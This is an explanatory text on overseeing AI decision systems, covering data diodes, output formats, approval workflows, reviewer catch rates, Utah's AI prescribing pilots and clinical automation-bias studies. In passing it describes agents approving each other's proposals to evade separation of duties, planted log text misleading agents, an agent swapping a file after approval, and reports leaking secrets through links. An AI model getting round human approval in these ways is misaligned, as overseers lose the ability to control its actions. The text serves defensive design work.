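A specialist outside the plant can see a fault through a diode but can't fix it, so somebody has to travel to the site or guide the staff by phone. At a remote site, this can make an outage much longer. Some plants may prefer a temporary connection that staff plug in for a repair and then remove. The diode offers no protection while that connection is plugged in, and staff may forget to remove it. The NRC's March 2026 guide allows remote access where a task needs it, but requires the plant to specify the conditions and ensure that the access opens no route for an attack.

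Updates also need another way in, often a memory stick or a laptop. The NRC's 2022 draft advises plants to use several different measures to make sure that an update contains no known malware and that nobody alters it on the way. A scan for known malware can miss new malware, so the plant should also test the update on spare equipment first. If the pump model runs outside the diode, engineers can update it without bringing anything into the plant.

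A diode also prevents a computer from setting its clock the usual way, which is to send a request to a time server on the other side and measure how long the reply takes. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains about 1.7 seconds a day, or 52 seconds in 30 days. If vibration readings and valve movements carry times from two clocks that have drifted apart, the model may wrongly infer that the pump started shaking before the valve moved.

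The plant can avoid this by timestamping all its data from one clock before it crosses the diode. The outer computer still needs an accurate clock to tell whether a reading is recent. Each side can have its own satellite receiver, but the plant's receiver accepts a signal from outside. A false signal could shift the plant's clock, so the inventory should list the receiver as a route into the plant.

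## Choosing what the system may output and who approves it

A data diode keeps the pump model from sending commands into the plant, but operators still read the model's forecast and may stop the pump because of it. The designer therefore has to decide what form the output takes and who must approve any action based on it.

### From a private record to acting alone

The hospital's warning software could deliver its results in at least seven ways, listed here from least to most influence.

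| Output | Example | Who decides last | What it takes to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | The software stores a score that nobody treating the patient sees | The doctor, without the score | Nothing |
| Answer when asked | The doctor opens a page to see the score | The doctor | Ignoring a number |
| Raise an alert | The doctor's phone buzzes when the score is high | The doctor | Dismissing the alert, and perhaps giving a reason |
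| Rank options | The software lists three treatments, its preferred one first | The doctor | Reading past the first, or thinking of a fourth |
| Pre-fill an order | An antibiotic order appears, ready to sign | The doctor | Deleting the order and writing another |
| Act unless vetoed | The order goes to the pharmacy after 15 minutes unless the doctor cancels it | The doctor, if there is time; otherwise the software | Noticing the order and cancelling it before the deadline |
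| Act alone | The software sends the order immediately | The software | Finding out, then stopping the drug |

A silent trial uses the first of these. The order is approximate, because an alert that interrupts a doctor all day may have more influence than a ranked list that few people open.

The veto is the biggest change, because from that level on, treatment starts unless someone stops it. Suppose doctors miss 10 percent of messages for more than 15 minutes because they are with other patients. Requiring a signature on each order would then make 10 percent of orders late, while giving doctors only a veto would let 10 percent go ahead unread. A veto is sometimes the better choice because a late antibiotic can also harm a patient, but the hospital shouldn't describe it as review.

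Utah's AI office takes the same view in a draft law it posted on November 24, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), "meaningful review" under the draft means that a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and can change or reject it. Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it does not count, and neither does confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete.

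Even when the doctor makes the final decision, the effort each option takes can affect the choice. If signing a pre-filled order takes five seconds and writing a different one takes two minutes, a doctor with mild doubts has a reason to sign. Trials on clinicians can measure how often doctors sign despite such doubts. The designer can reduce the difference in effort in advance by leaving the dose blank, or by putting a button for an empty order next to the sign button.

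### Narrowing the channel

Free text can mislead the reader or carry secrets, and a fixed format leaves less room for either. In Jing's system, for example, an agent can submit a typed record with an operation from a fixed list and the full location of each file, so the gate can check the request without interpreting a command.

Suppose the log agent may now propose repairs as well as report faults. Each proposal names one of 8 actions, one of 400 servers and one of 16 reasons. There are 8 × 400 × 16 = 51,200 possible proposals, so each carries less than 16 bits of information. By contrast, a 2,000-character report has room for many 256-bit keys, along with a persuasive argument for a bad repair.

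Nolla Health similarly restricts its AI, which prescribes acne treatments in Utah. The system can select only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

Output in a fixed format can still be false. Planted text, for example, can lead the log agent to name the wrong server. A format can even cause errors if it gives the model no way to express doubt, because a model that must pick one of 16 reasons will pick one even when none fits. The list should therefore include "none of these" and "not enough information".

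The designer should also limit how many outputs the system produces and how fast. If the log agent wrongly decides that all 400 servers need a restart, a limit of one restart every ten minutes means it restarts only about six in the first hour, which gives an engineer time to stop it. Limits on alerts need more care. If the hospital allows 20 alerts a day and the software uses them all by noon, a patient who deteriorates in the afternoon gets none. It is safer to raise the alert threshold or put less urgent alerts in a list, and to tell a person whenever the system reaches its limit. Otherwise, an attacker could trigger trivial alerts to use up the allowance and hide a real one.

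Each claim should come with its evidence. If the log agent reports that the database is causing slow pages, it should give the line numbers of the supporting log entries. Software outside the model should copy those lines from the log into the report, because a model that retypes them may alter or invent one. The engineer can see that the lines are genuine but still has to judge whether they support the claim and whether the agent left out others that contradict it.

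These references should not be web links, which can leak data just as outside images can. Many chat and email programs fetch a link as soon as a message arrives, to show a preview, so data can leak before anybody clicks. The program that displays the report should therefore turn off previews and images, and show any address as plain text. If engineers want to click through to a log line, the display program can build the link from the line number, so the link can lead only to the company's own log viewer.

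### Binding an approval to one action

Once an agent may propose changes, the company should have a separate program, the executor, carry them out. The agent's account can submit requests but has no permission to execute them, and the executor acts only on approved requests. Security specialists call this separation of duties. Accountants used it long before computers to stop one employee from both requesting and authorising a payment.

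The approval has to cover the exact action, so that the agent cannot swap the file afterwards, as it could in Jing's first version. A sound design works in this order:

1. The agent submits a request, such as a script that deletes old files on server 112.
2. Software stores a copy that the agent cannot alter and computes its hash, a short number that in practice changes whenever the contents do.
3. The reviewer reads the stored copy itself, not the agent's description of it.
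4. If the reviewer approves, the software records the hash, the reviewer's name and an expiry time.
5. The executor computes the hash again, runs the script only if the two match, and marks the approval as used.

The system should also treat a request as refused if nobody answers it within a fixed time, as Jing's gate does, rather than let it go ahead unless someone vetoes it.

The hash ensures that the script hasn't changed since approval, but the files it acts on still can. Suppose the script deletes everything in a folder called *old*. The reviewer looks at noon and finds 30 outdated files. At 12:20 a colleague moves this year's invoices there. At 12:30 the script's hash still matches, so the executor runs it and deletes the invoices. The request should therefore list the 30 files by name with a hash of each, and the executor should refuse if any of them has changed.

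Microsoft recommends limiting permissions in the same way. An agent has minimal permissions by default, can receive more temporarily for a specific task, and loses the extra permissions automatically when the task ends. High-impact actions, such as deleting data or changing someone's privileges, need further approval.

### When agents approve one another

Separation of duties relies on the proposer and the approver being independent. A person cannot easily approve their own request, but according to an industry analysis cited by Jing, agents can do so by passing requests through each other.

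Suppose a company has two agents with separate accounts, and either may approve the other's proposals. Agent A asks agent B to propose deleting some backups, then approves the proposal. The record shows two names, as the rule requires, although A made both decisions. This can happen without collusion. A planted sentence in a shared log could lead both agents to the same conclusion, or B might treat A's message as an instruction.

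Even without such routing, a second agent may add little if it misses the same harmful proposals as the first. Two checkers that each miss 30 percent would together miss only 9 percent if their errors were independent, but two copies of one model reading the same text may together miss close to 30 percent.

The company can prevent the loop by recording where each request began and barring every agent that contributed to the request from approving it. A person should approve actions that are hard to undo. That person must not delegate the approval to an assistant agent, because that would restore the loop while recording the approval under the person's name.

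### What a reviewer catches

Human approval also lets some harmful actions through. Suppose the log agent makes 200 proposals a week and 2 percent of them, or four, are harmful. A reviewer who reads carefully catches 70 percent of harmful proposals. If the reviewer reads all 200 carefully, the number that pass is:

4 × 0.3 = 1.2 a week

If the reviewer reads only a quarter carefully and approves the rest unread, one harmful proposal on average falls in the careful quarter and three fall outside it:

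(1 × 0.3) + 3 = 3.3 a week

The approval step then stops only 0.7 of the four harmful proposals, yet the company's records show that a person approved every change.

Lack of time alone can produce this result. At five minutes each, 200 proposals a week take almost 17 hours to review, so a reviewer with about four hours can read only about 50. Under Utah's draft law, a clinician with too many outputs or too little time also does not provide meaningful review.

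Better sorting helps more than asking the reviewer to try harder. Suppose simple rules, such as "anything that deletes data", pick out 50 proposals that contain three of the four harmful ones. A reviewer who reads only those 50 carefully lets through (3 × 0.3) + 1 = 1.9 harmful proposals a week, in the same four hours. The company could also limit the agent to 50 proposals a week. If 2 percent are still harmful, a reviewer with time to read them all lets through only 0.3.

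A second reviewer is expensive, and how much one helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose there are 4 harmful proposals a week, both reviewers read everything, and each misses 30 percent. If their mistakes are independent, an average of 0.36 harmful proposals pass each week (4 × 0.3 × 0.3). But the ones that the first reviewer misses are probably the hardest to spot. If the second catches only 30 percent of those, 0.84 still pass (4 × 0.3 × 0.7). Each reviewer may also read less carefully, knowing that the other will look.

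A company rarely knows how often its reviewers catch harmful proposals, but it can estimate the rate by inserting some that the executor will refuse to run. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 inserted proposals, the true rate could be from about 48 to 85 percent.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot that gradually removes physicians' approval of an AI system's prescriptions. Adults with acne that is not severe scan their faces with a phone and answer questions, and Nolla Health's AI can prescribe a treatment without an office visit. Physicians' review loosens in three stages, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026) quotes the company's description, which includes the conditions for moving from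 one stage to the next.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it | At least four weeks; 95 percent agreement with physicians; no serious adverse events; written approval from the state |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Every prescription, afterwards | At least eight weeks; the same targets and approval |
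| 3 | Later patients | A sample, afterwards, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None; this is the last stage |

Accounts of the review process differ. According to the company, two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage, reviews take place at least weekly in the second, and the later sample is 10 percent a month. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third.

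Of the seven kinds of output, the pilot goes from pre-filled orders to acting alone in one step, after 100 patients. The second and third stages differ only in how likely a physician is to find a mistake and how soon. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 are wrong. A random 10 percent sample has about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing all 10, though a side effect might reveal one. Under Utah's own draft law, neither samples nor checks after the fact would count as meaningful review. The draft would still allow such systems, but only under a special agreement with the state, like Nolla's.

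The targets for leaving the first stage are not very demanding. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate still extends to about 3 percent. This result also measures the AI and the physicians together, because physicians can reject a dangerous prescription before anyone uses it. The agreement rate is a better measure of the AI alone, but Nolla had already reported that clinicians agreed with over 96 percent of its recommendations, so a 95 percent target requires no improvement. For Legion Health, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, the Utah Office of AI Policy set stricter targets of over 98 percent agreement on the first 250 requests and over 99 percent on the next 1,000.

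An agreement rate is also hard to interpret unless you know how often two physicians agree. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish that comparison and the results that justified each change of stage.

Acne is a sensible place for the pilot to start because topical treatments for it carry little risk. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also requires Nolla to follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment.

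### Widening permissions on a good record

Under Utah's approach, a system can earn more freedom. Pilots leave supervision "on evidence, not on schedule", in the words of the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and a missed benchmark stops the advance. There is a good case for this, because review takes time that physicians could spend on harder cases, and a reviewer who approves nearly everything may stop reading. Some benefits are also hard to measure until the system works with less supervision. About three months after Doctronic, another company, began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah, physicians still approved every request. The state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

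Others think the state is moving too fast. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to end the Doctronic pilot (Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*). Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites medical scholars' concern that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous" in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026). The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. Those safeguards are useful, but the automatic referral works only if the system recognises that a case is difficult, so it would not catch a mistake the system made confidently.

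A system can also have a good record because it has faced only easy conditions. In the same three months, neither Doctronic nor the public reported a serious safety incident, but outside testers who attacked the system found potential weaknesses. Ordinary patients had probably not tried to exploit them. Similarly, an agent's behavior when reading a thousand harmless logs is little evidence of how it would respond to an instruction planted in one.

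The length of record needed depends mostly on how much damage a mistake does. Dropping a review saves money if

p × c × H < r

where p is the share of proposals that are harmful, c is the share of those that the reviewer catches, H is the number of hours needed to repair the damage from one, and r is the number of hours a review takes. Suppose a review takes five minutes and catches 70 percent. If a needless restart of a spare server costs half an hour, dropping the review pays as long as fewer than 24 percent of the proposals are harmful. For a database change that could cost 200 hours, the limit is 1 in 1,680.

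To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below that limit, the company would need about 5,000 consecutive proposals with no harmful ones, counting any the reviewer caught. This would take 25 weeks at 200 database changes a week, and almost ten years at 10 a week. So a good record on rare and damaging actions will almost never be long enough to justify dropping approval.

The company should therefore widen permissions one type of action at a time. Utah moved the Doctronic pilot toward this approach. Originally, the whole system could advance after 250 prescriptions, so a long record with one kind of drug could have allowed it to renew others it had hardly handled. Now each group of medications must reach 250 prescriptions of its own, and the state must still approve the move.

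Companies also need a way to narrow permissions again. Microsoft advises them to require fresh approval whenever an agent's workflow changes materially. A new model is such a change, even if its vendor calls it an improvement, because the 5,000 clean proposals came from the old model. The company should put the new model under full review and start a new count.

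## Measuring how far people follow the output

Letting a doctor make the final decision limits a warning system's influence only if the doctor sometimes disagrees with it. If doctors accept every recommendation, the software in effect controls the treatment, even though it can only write a score. The hospital therefore needs to know how often people follow the output, especially when it is wrong.

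Automation bias, or relying too readily on a machine, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by giving antibiotics to a patient with no infection because the score was high. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because no alert appeared, for example by passing over a sick patient whose score was low.

The follow rate is how often people adopt the system's advice when they would otherwise have decided differently. It leaves out cases where the person already agreed, because the advice changed nothing there. A hospital should calculate one follow rate for correct advice, which should be high, and another for wrong advice, which should be low.

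### What follow rates do to 1,000 cases

Suppose clinicians decide whether each of 1,000 patients needs urgent treatment. On their own, they are wrong in 15 percent of cases. The software's advice is wrong in 8 percent, and its errors are independent of theirs. Clinicians who would have been right on their own follow 40 percent of the wrong advice they receive, and those who would have been wrong follow 60 percent of the correct advice.

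| Clinician alone | Advice | Cases | Effect of the advice | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 782 | None | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 68 | 40 percent follow it | 27.2 |
| Wrong | Right | 138 | 60 percent adopt it | 55.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | None | 12 |
| Total | | 1,000 | | 94.4 |

Errors fall from 150 to about 94, so the software is worth having. But the software, which has no write access, caused about 27 of the remaining errors. Those patients would have received the right decision without it. The hospital will miss these new errors if it compares only its total errors before and after introducing the software.

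In general, advice reduces the number of errors when

h × (1 − a) × R > (1 − h) × a × W

where h is the clinicians' own error rate, a is the advice's error rate, R is the follow rate for right advice and W is the follow rate for wrong advice. With the follow rates in the example, the advice would still help until it was wrong about 21 percent of the time, which is more often than the clinicians are.

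Clinicians need help telling right advice from wrong, because just telling them to be more sceptical can increase their total errors. If a warning halved how often they followed both right and wrong advice, new errors would fall from 27 to 14, but total errors would rise from 94 to 122 because they would also reject more right advice.

Following the advice every time would leave only 80 errors, fewer than the clinicians make when they choose whether to follow it, so having a person decide doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. This doesn't settle whether to remove the clinicians, because the 8 percent error rate may not hold for unusual patients, and a needless treatment counts the same as a missed infection in these totals.

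### Two ways to measure a follow rate

The most direct method is to record each decision before and after the person sees the advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, did this with 223 dermatologists, who each judged 24 pictures of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's answer on the same scale and could move the slider. The researchers told them that the AI was right about 80 percent of the time, and had it give wrong answers on five pictures.

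Dermatologists who started with a wrong answer adopted right advice in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10 percent. Those who started with a right answer followed wrong advice in 82 of 569, or 14 percent. The dermatologists' accuracy rose by about one percentage point. At these rates, the 150 errors in the example would fall only to about 146.

Küper and colleagues also calculated the weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards it:

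(second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A dermatologist who starts at 20, sees advice of 80 and moves to 35 gives the advice a weight of 15/60, or 0.25. The answer is still "benign", so the follow rate does not capture the shift, even though the doctor is now less certain and might order another test. The two measures can also conflict. The dermatologists relied slightly more on right advice than on wrong advice when measured by weight, but less when measured by follow rate.

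Recording a first answer probably changes people's behaviour, because they have to examine the case before they see the advice and may then be reluctant to contradict themselves. On a ward, the score may already be on the screen when the doctor starts to think about the patient, so doctors could follow it more often than people do when they record an answer first.

Randomising whether people see the advice avoids this problem. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain conduct 260 consultations in which a language model played the patient. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but a computer randomly determined whether the doctor could see them.

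When the assistant was wrong and doctors could see its suggestions, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57 percent. When the suggestions were hidden, doctors still gave the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant in 19 of 47 consultations, or 40 percent, so many of those who saw the suggestions would have made the same mistake anyway. The difference between the groups could be due to chance.

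If S is the share who agree with advice they can see, and H is the share who agree with hidden advice, the follow rate is approximately

(S − H) / (1 − H)

This assumes that nobody rejects a diagnosis just because the AI suggested it. For wrong advice, the result is (0.57 − 0.40) / 0.60, or about 28 percent. For right advice, doctors agreed with it in 82 percent of consultations when they could see it and 64 percent when they could not, so the follow rate is about 50 percent. Both estimates are rough, but they are much closer than Küper and colleagues' to the rates in the 1,000-case example.

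The hidden suggestions also show that clinicians and software often get the same cases wrong. If 40 percent of the wrong advice in the example concerned cases that clinicians would get wrong anyway, the total would be about 98 errors, 19 of them new. The overlap is probably smaller on an ordinary ward, because Cusacovich and colleagues chose difficult cases.

Randomising case by case can fail if clinicians learn from the advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes at a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Over the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response included a serious alert fell from 45 to 35 percent, apparently because clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered these alerts. A clinician who has used such a tool for months may decide differently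 even when it is off. A hospital can instead randomise by clinician, so that some always have the advice and others never do.

Either method needs many cases, because wrong advice is rare in a good system. In the example, only 68 of the 1,000 cases can be used to measure how often clinicians abandon a right decision. If they do so in 40 percent of those cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 28 to 52 percent. Someone also has to establish which advice was right, and the patient's outcome is an unreliable guide because treatment may have changed it. Researchers get around both problems by planting errors in cases with known answers. They can't safely do this with real patients, so most of the evidence comes from written cases and stored images.

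### Experiments with wrong advice

A 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues is probably the best-known warning about automation bias. As Sánchez (2026) describes it in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

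Later experiments tested language models. From June to August 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, which they reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o, while the rest could consult recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70 percent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

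The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 23 percentage points.

The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped because, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group. It also had no group without advice, so some of the gap may come from one group missing good advice rather than from physicians abandoning right answers.

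*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) found even more acceptance of wrong advice. In this pilot, 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 recommendations, of which 11 were wrong. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50 percent) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16 percent). They accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though, on average, they trusted them less than the right ones, so asking staff whether they trust a system does not adequately replace recording what they do. The 50 percent is an acceptance rate, not a follow rate, because nobody recorded what the participants would have decided alone, and some probably already held the same wrong view.

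In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 student and qualified radiographers judged X-rays of arms and hands before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of 21 examinations, so the study didn't need planted errors. Students said they changed their minds after 33 percent of the AI's diagnoses, and qualified radiographers after 19 percent. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for students and about 4 for qualified radiographers, while both groups improved by 13 to 15 points when it was right.

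Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no bad recommendation to blame. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read the same 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results for 14 cases where the AI failed to flag a cancer. Readers typically detected 71 percent of these cancers on their own, but only 39 percent with the AI. Their eyes also settled on fewer points per second in these cases.

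When the AI flagged something harmless, the same readers correctly cleared more patients with the AI than without it. Many of these false flags carried low scores, which may have reassured the readers. A designer who worries only about false flags could therefore overlook the more harmful error.

### Why the results differ

The experiments used different tasks, error rates and comparisons, so their percentages do not measure the same thing.

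| Study | Task | Share of advice that was wrong | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Rating mammograms | 30% | Wrong advice with right advice |
| Küper and colleagues | Judging skin lesions | 21% | The same people before and after advice |
| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnosing written cases | 50% in one group | Flawed advice with unaltered advice |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Judging recommendations | 52% | Acceptance of wrong and right advice |
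| Rainey and colleagues | Reading X-rays | 43% | The same people before and after advice |
| Taib and colleagues | Reading mammograms | 47% | The same people with and without AI |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Simulated consultations | 38% | Visible advice with hidden advice |

Expertise explains part of the difference. Küper and colleagues studied specialists doing a familiar task, and those with more experience relied less on the AI. In the mammography and X-ray studies, experience reduced the harm from wrong advice but did not eliminate it. The contrast was larger in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026). When the AI was wrong, trainees never reached the right diagnosis, while fully trained clinicians did so 67 percent of the time. But these figures come from only about ten decisions, so they give little indication of the size of the difference.

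Time pressure seems likely to matter because checking takes time, but these experiments offer little direct evidence. Choudhury and colleagues gave half their participants 45 seconds per case and the rest no limit, and both groups accepted about 50 percent of the wrong recommendations. However, the groups saw different cases, which could have hidden an effect, and working under a time limit in a quiet room is different from working on a ward with patients waiting.

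A spot that software marks on a scan is much easier for a radiologist to check than a diagnosis in fluent prose, which can take as much reasoning to check as starting afresh. Sánchez suggests that this difference may explain why AI raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women in a large Swedish screening trial, while access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' scores on written cases. The explanation is plausible, but neither trial tested it. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. Difficulty of checking could explain that result too.

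A hospital can't take a follow rate from an experiment where half the advice was wrong and apply it to software that is wrong 8 percent of the time. People who see many errors may become suspicious, and trust fell during the X-ray study. When real software makes few errors, people may stop checking, so they could follow a larger share of the wrong recommendations than people do in an experiment. The total harm could still be lower, because there would be fewer wrong recommendations to follow.

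Written cases leave out much of what happens with real patients. A doctor can examine the patient, repeat a blood test or wait an hour, and any of these might expose bad advice. A doctor who is responsible for the result may also check more carefully than a volunteer. But doctors at work also face interruptions and fatigue, so nobody can say in advance whether they will follow the output more or less often on the ward than in written cases.

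### Explanations, confidence displays and deciding first

Designers often add explanations so that people can detect mistakes. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, these features made the AI easier to understand or improved accuracy. In 22, including some of those 38, certain formats increased mental effort or led people to rely too much on the AI.

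The same kind of explanation can help in one study and harm in another. According to a summary of *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six radiologists showed automation bias in 36 percent of cases where the AI's reading was deliberately wrong. Highlighting the areas that influenced the AI cut this to about 17 percent. In Rainey and colleagues' study, similar highlights reduced accuracy from 66 to 58 percent on X-rays that showed an injury or disease. That AI performed poorly, so its highlights may have drawn attention to the wrong places. A hospital should test an explanation on cases where its own software is wrong before assuming that the explanation helps.

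A confidence figure is useful only if it is lower when the advice is wrong, but the X-ray AI gave one of its wrong diagnoses a confidence of 99.3 percent. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a more independent signal. It gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

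This is the strongest evidence here that a display can protect people from bad advice. The group saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The other models may also detect planted errors more easily than a model's natural mistakes, because models with similar training may make the same ones. If all three agreed with a natural mistake, the green light would make it more convincing.

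Another proposal is to have clinicians decide before they see the advice. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared this with showing the AI's analysis first, in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians who decided first scored 82 percent, and those who could see the analysis first scored 85 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the analysis first did significantly better, by 9 percentage points.

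Deciding first could still protect people when the AI is wrong. In this trial, the AI scored at least as well as the clinicians on the cases, and the researchers planted no errors, so anchoring on its answer usually did no harm. The researchers also saw signs that the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, had drawn on the clinician's answer. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the AI generate its advice before it receives the clinician's decision.

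Deciding before seeing the output produces the record needed to calculate a follow rate, even if it doesn't improve decisions. The hospital could require it for a random sample of cases to limit the extra work. It is less suitable for urgent alerts, because an alert is meant to draw attention to a patient nobody was considering.

### When people ignore alerts

People can also fail by rejecting correct advice. This was the larger problem among the dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues, who kept 1,245 wrong answers despite correct advice and abandoned only 82 correct answers because of wrong advice.

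Ignoring alerts can be a reasonable response when most are false. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals had installed before anyone tested it independently. A test on 38,455 hospital stays found that it flagged only a third of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. If staff ignore half the alerts at random, the model can help with only about 17 of every 100 sepsis cases, half of the 33 it flags.

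A higher alert threshold would reduce false alarms but leave more sick patients unflagged, and staff may overlook them, just as the mammogram readers overlooked cancers. The hospital should therefore choose the threshold by measuring both how accurate the software is and what staff do at each setting.

In the first version of AI Consult, the Nairobi clinics' tool, clinicians clicked a button to request feedback. They did so in only about 60 percent of visits and often disregarded correct feedback, so the clinics had to redesign the tool. The second version checks the notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal, but must open and acknowledge a red one before continuing.

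Korom and colleagues report having to fix several problems. Red alerts for missing details of a patient's history appeared so often that the clinics relaxed the threshold. Advice that arrived when the patient left for the pharmacy came too late, because the clinician had already explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check before the clinician had finished typing, which produced a series of pointless warnings.

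In a study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the redesigned tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Staff of the clinics and of OpenAI, whose model the tool used, co-wrote the study, but independent physicians rated the visits without knowing who the patients were. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to refer a child with a heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

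A later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients also did better. It randomised clinicians at 16 of the clinics and followed 9,691 patients. Epocrates reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other, a difference that was not significant. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were better with the tool. Experts judged more than 90 percent of 1,000 serious alerts safe and appropriate.

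These results are compatible, because most patients in primary care recover even if the clinician makes a mistake. The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. A trial would need more than 60,000 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2.0 to 1.7 percent. So the tool improved decisions, but we still don't know whether it improved patients' health.

A record that a clinician acknowledged an alert doesn't show that they followed it, because they may have clicked only to clear the screen. The hospital should also record whether the treatment plan changed. Even then, staff may reject many alerts because they are careless or because the alerts are bad, and they may reject almost none because the software is excellent or because they accept alerts without thinking. To tell these apart, the hospital can ask a reviewer who doesn't know what the clinician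 did to judge a random sample of alerts, then compare how often staff followed the correct alerts with how often they followed the incorrect ones.

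## When a prediction changes the outcome it predicts

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Suppose hospital software issues an alert, a doctor responds by prescribing antibiotics, and the patient recovers. Reviewers usually judge whether an alert was correct by what happened to the patient, but here the patient may have recovered because the alert was false or because the treatment worked. Some performative predictions prevent the outcome they predict, while others cause it. Both kinds can mislead a hospital about whether its software helps patients.

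### When the data depend on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default and charges the riskier ones more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The model only produces a number, but that number changes the data that the bank will later use to test the model.

Machine learning usually assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, which specifies how often each combination of features and outcomes occurs. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ). Here θ stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution that results when people act on that model's predictions. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a case z, its performative risk is

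PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a model can have low performative risk either by predicting well or by making the world easier to predict.

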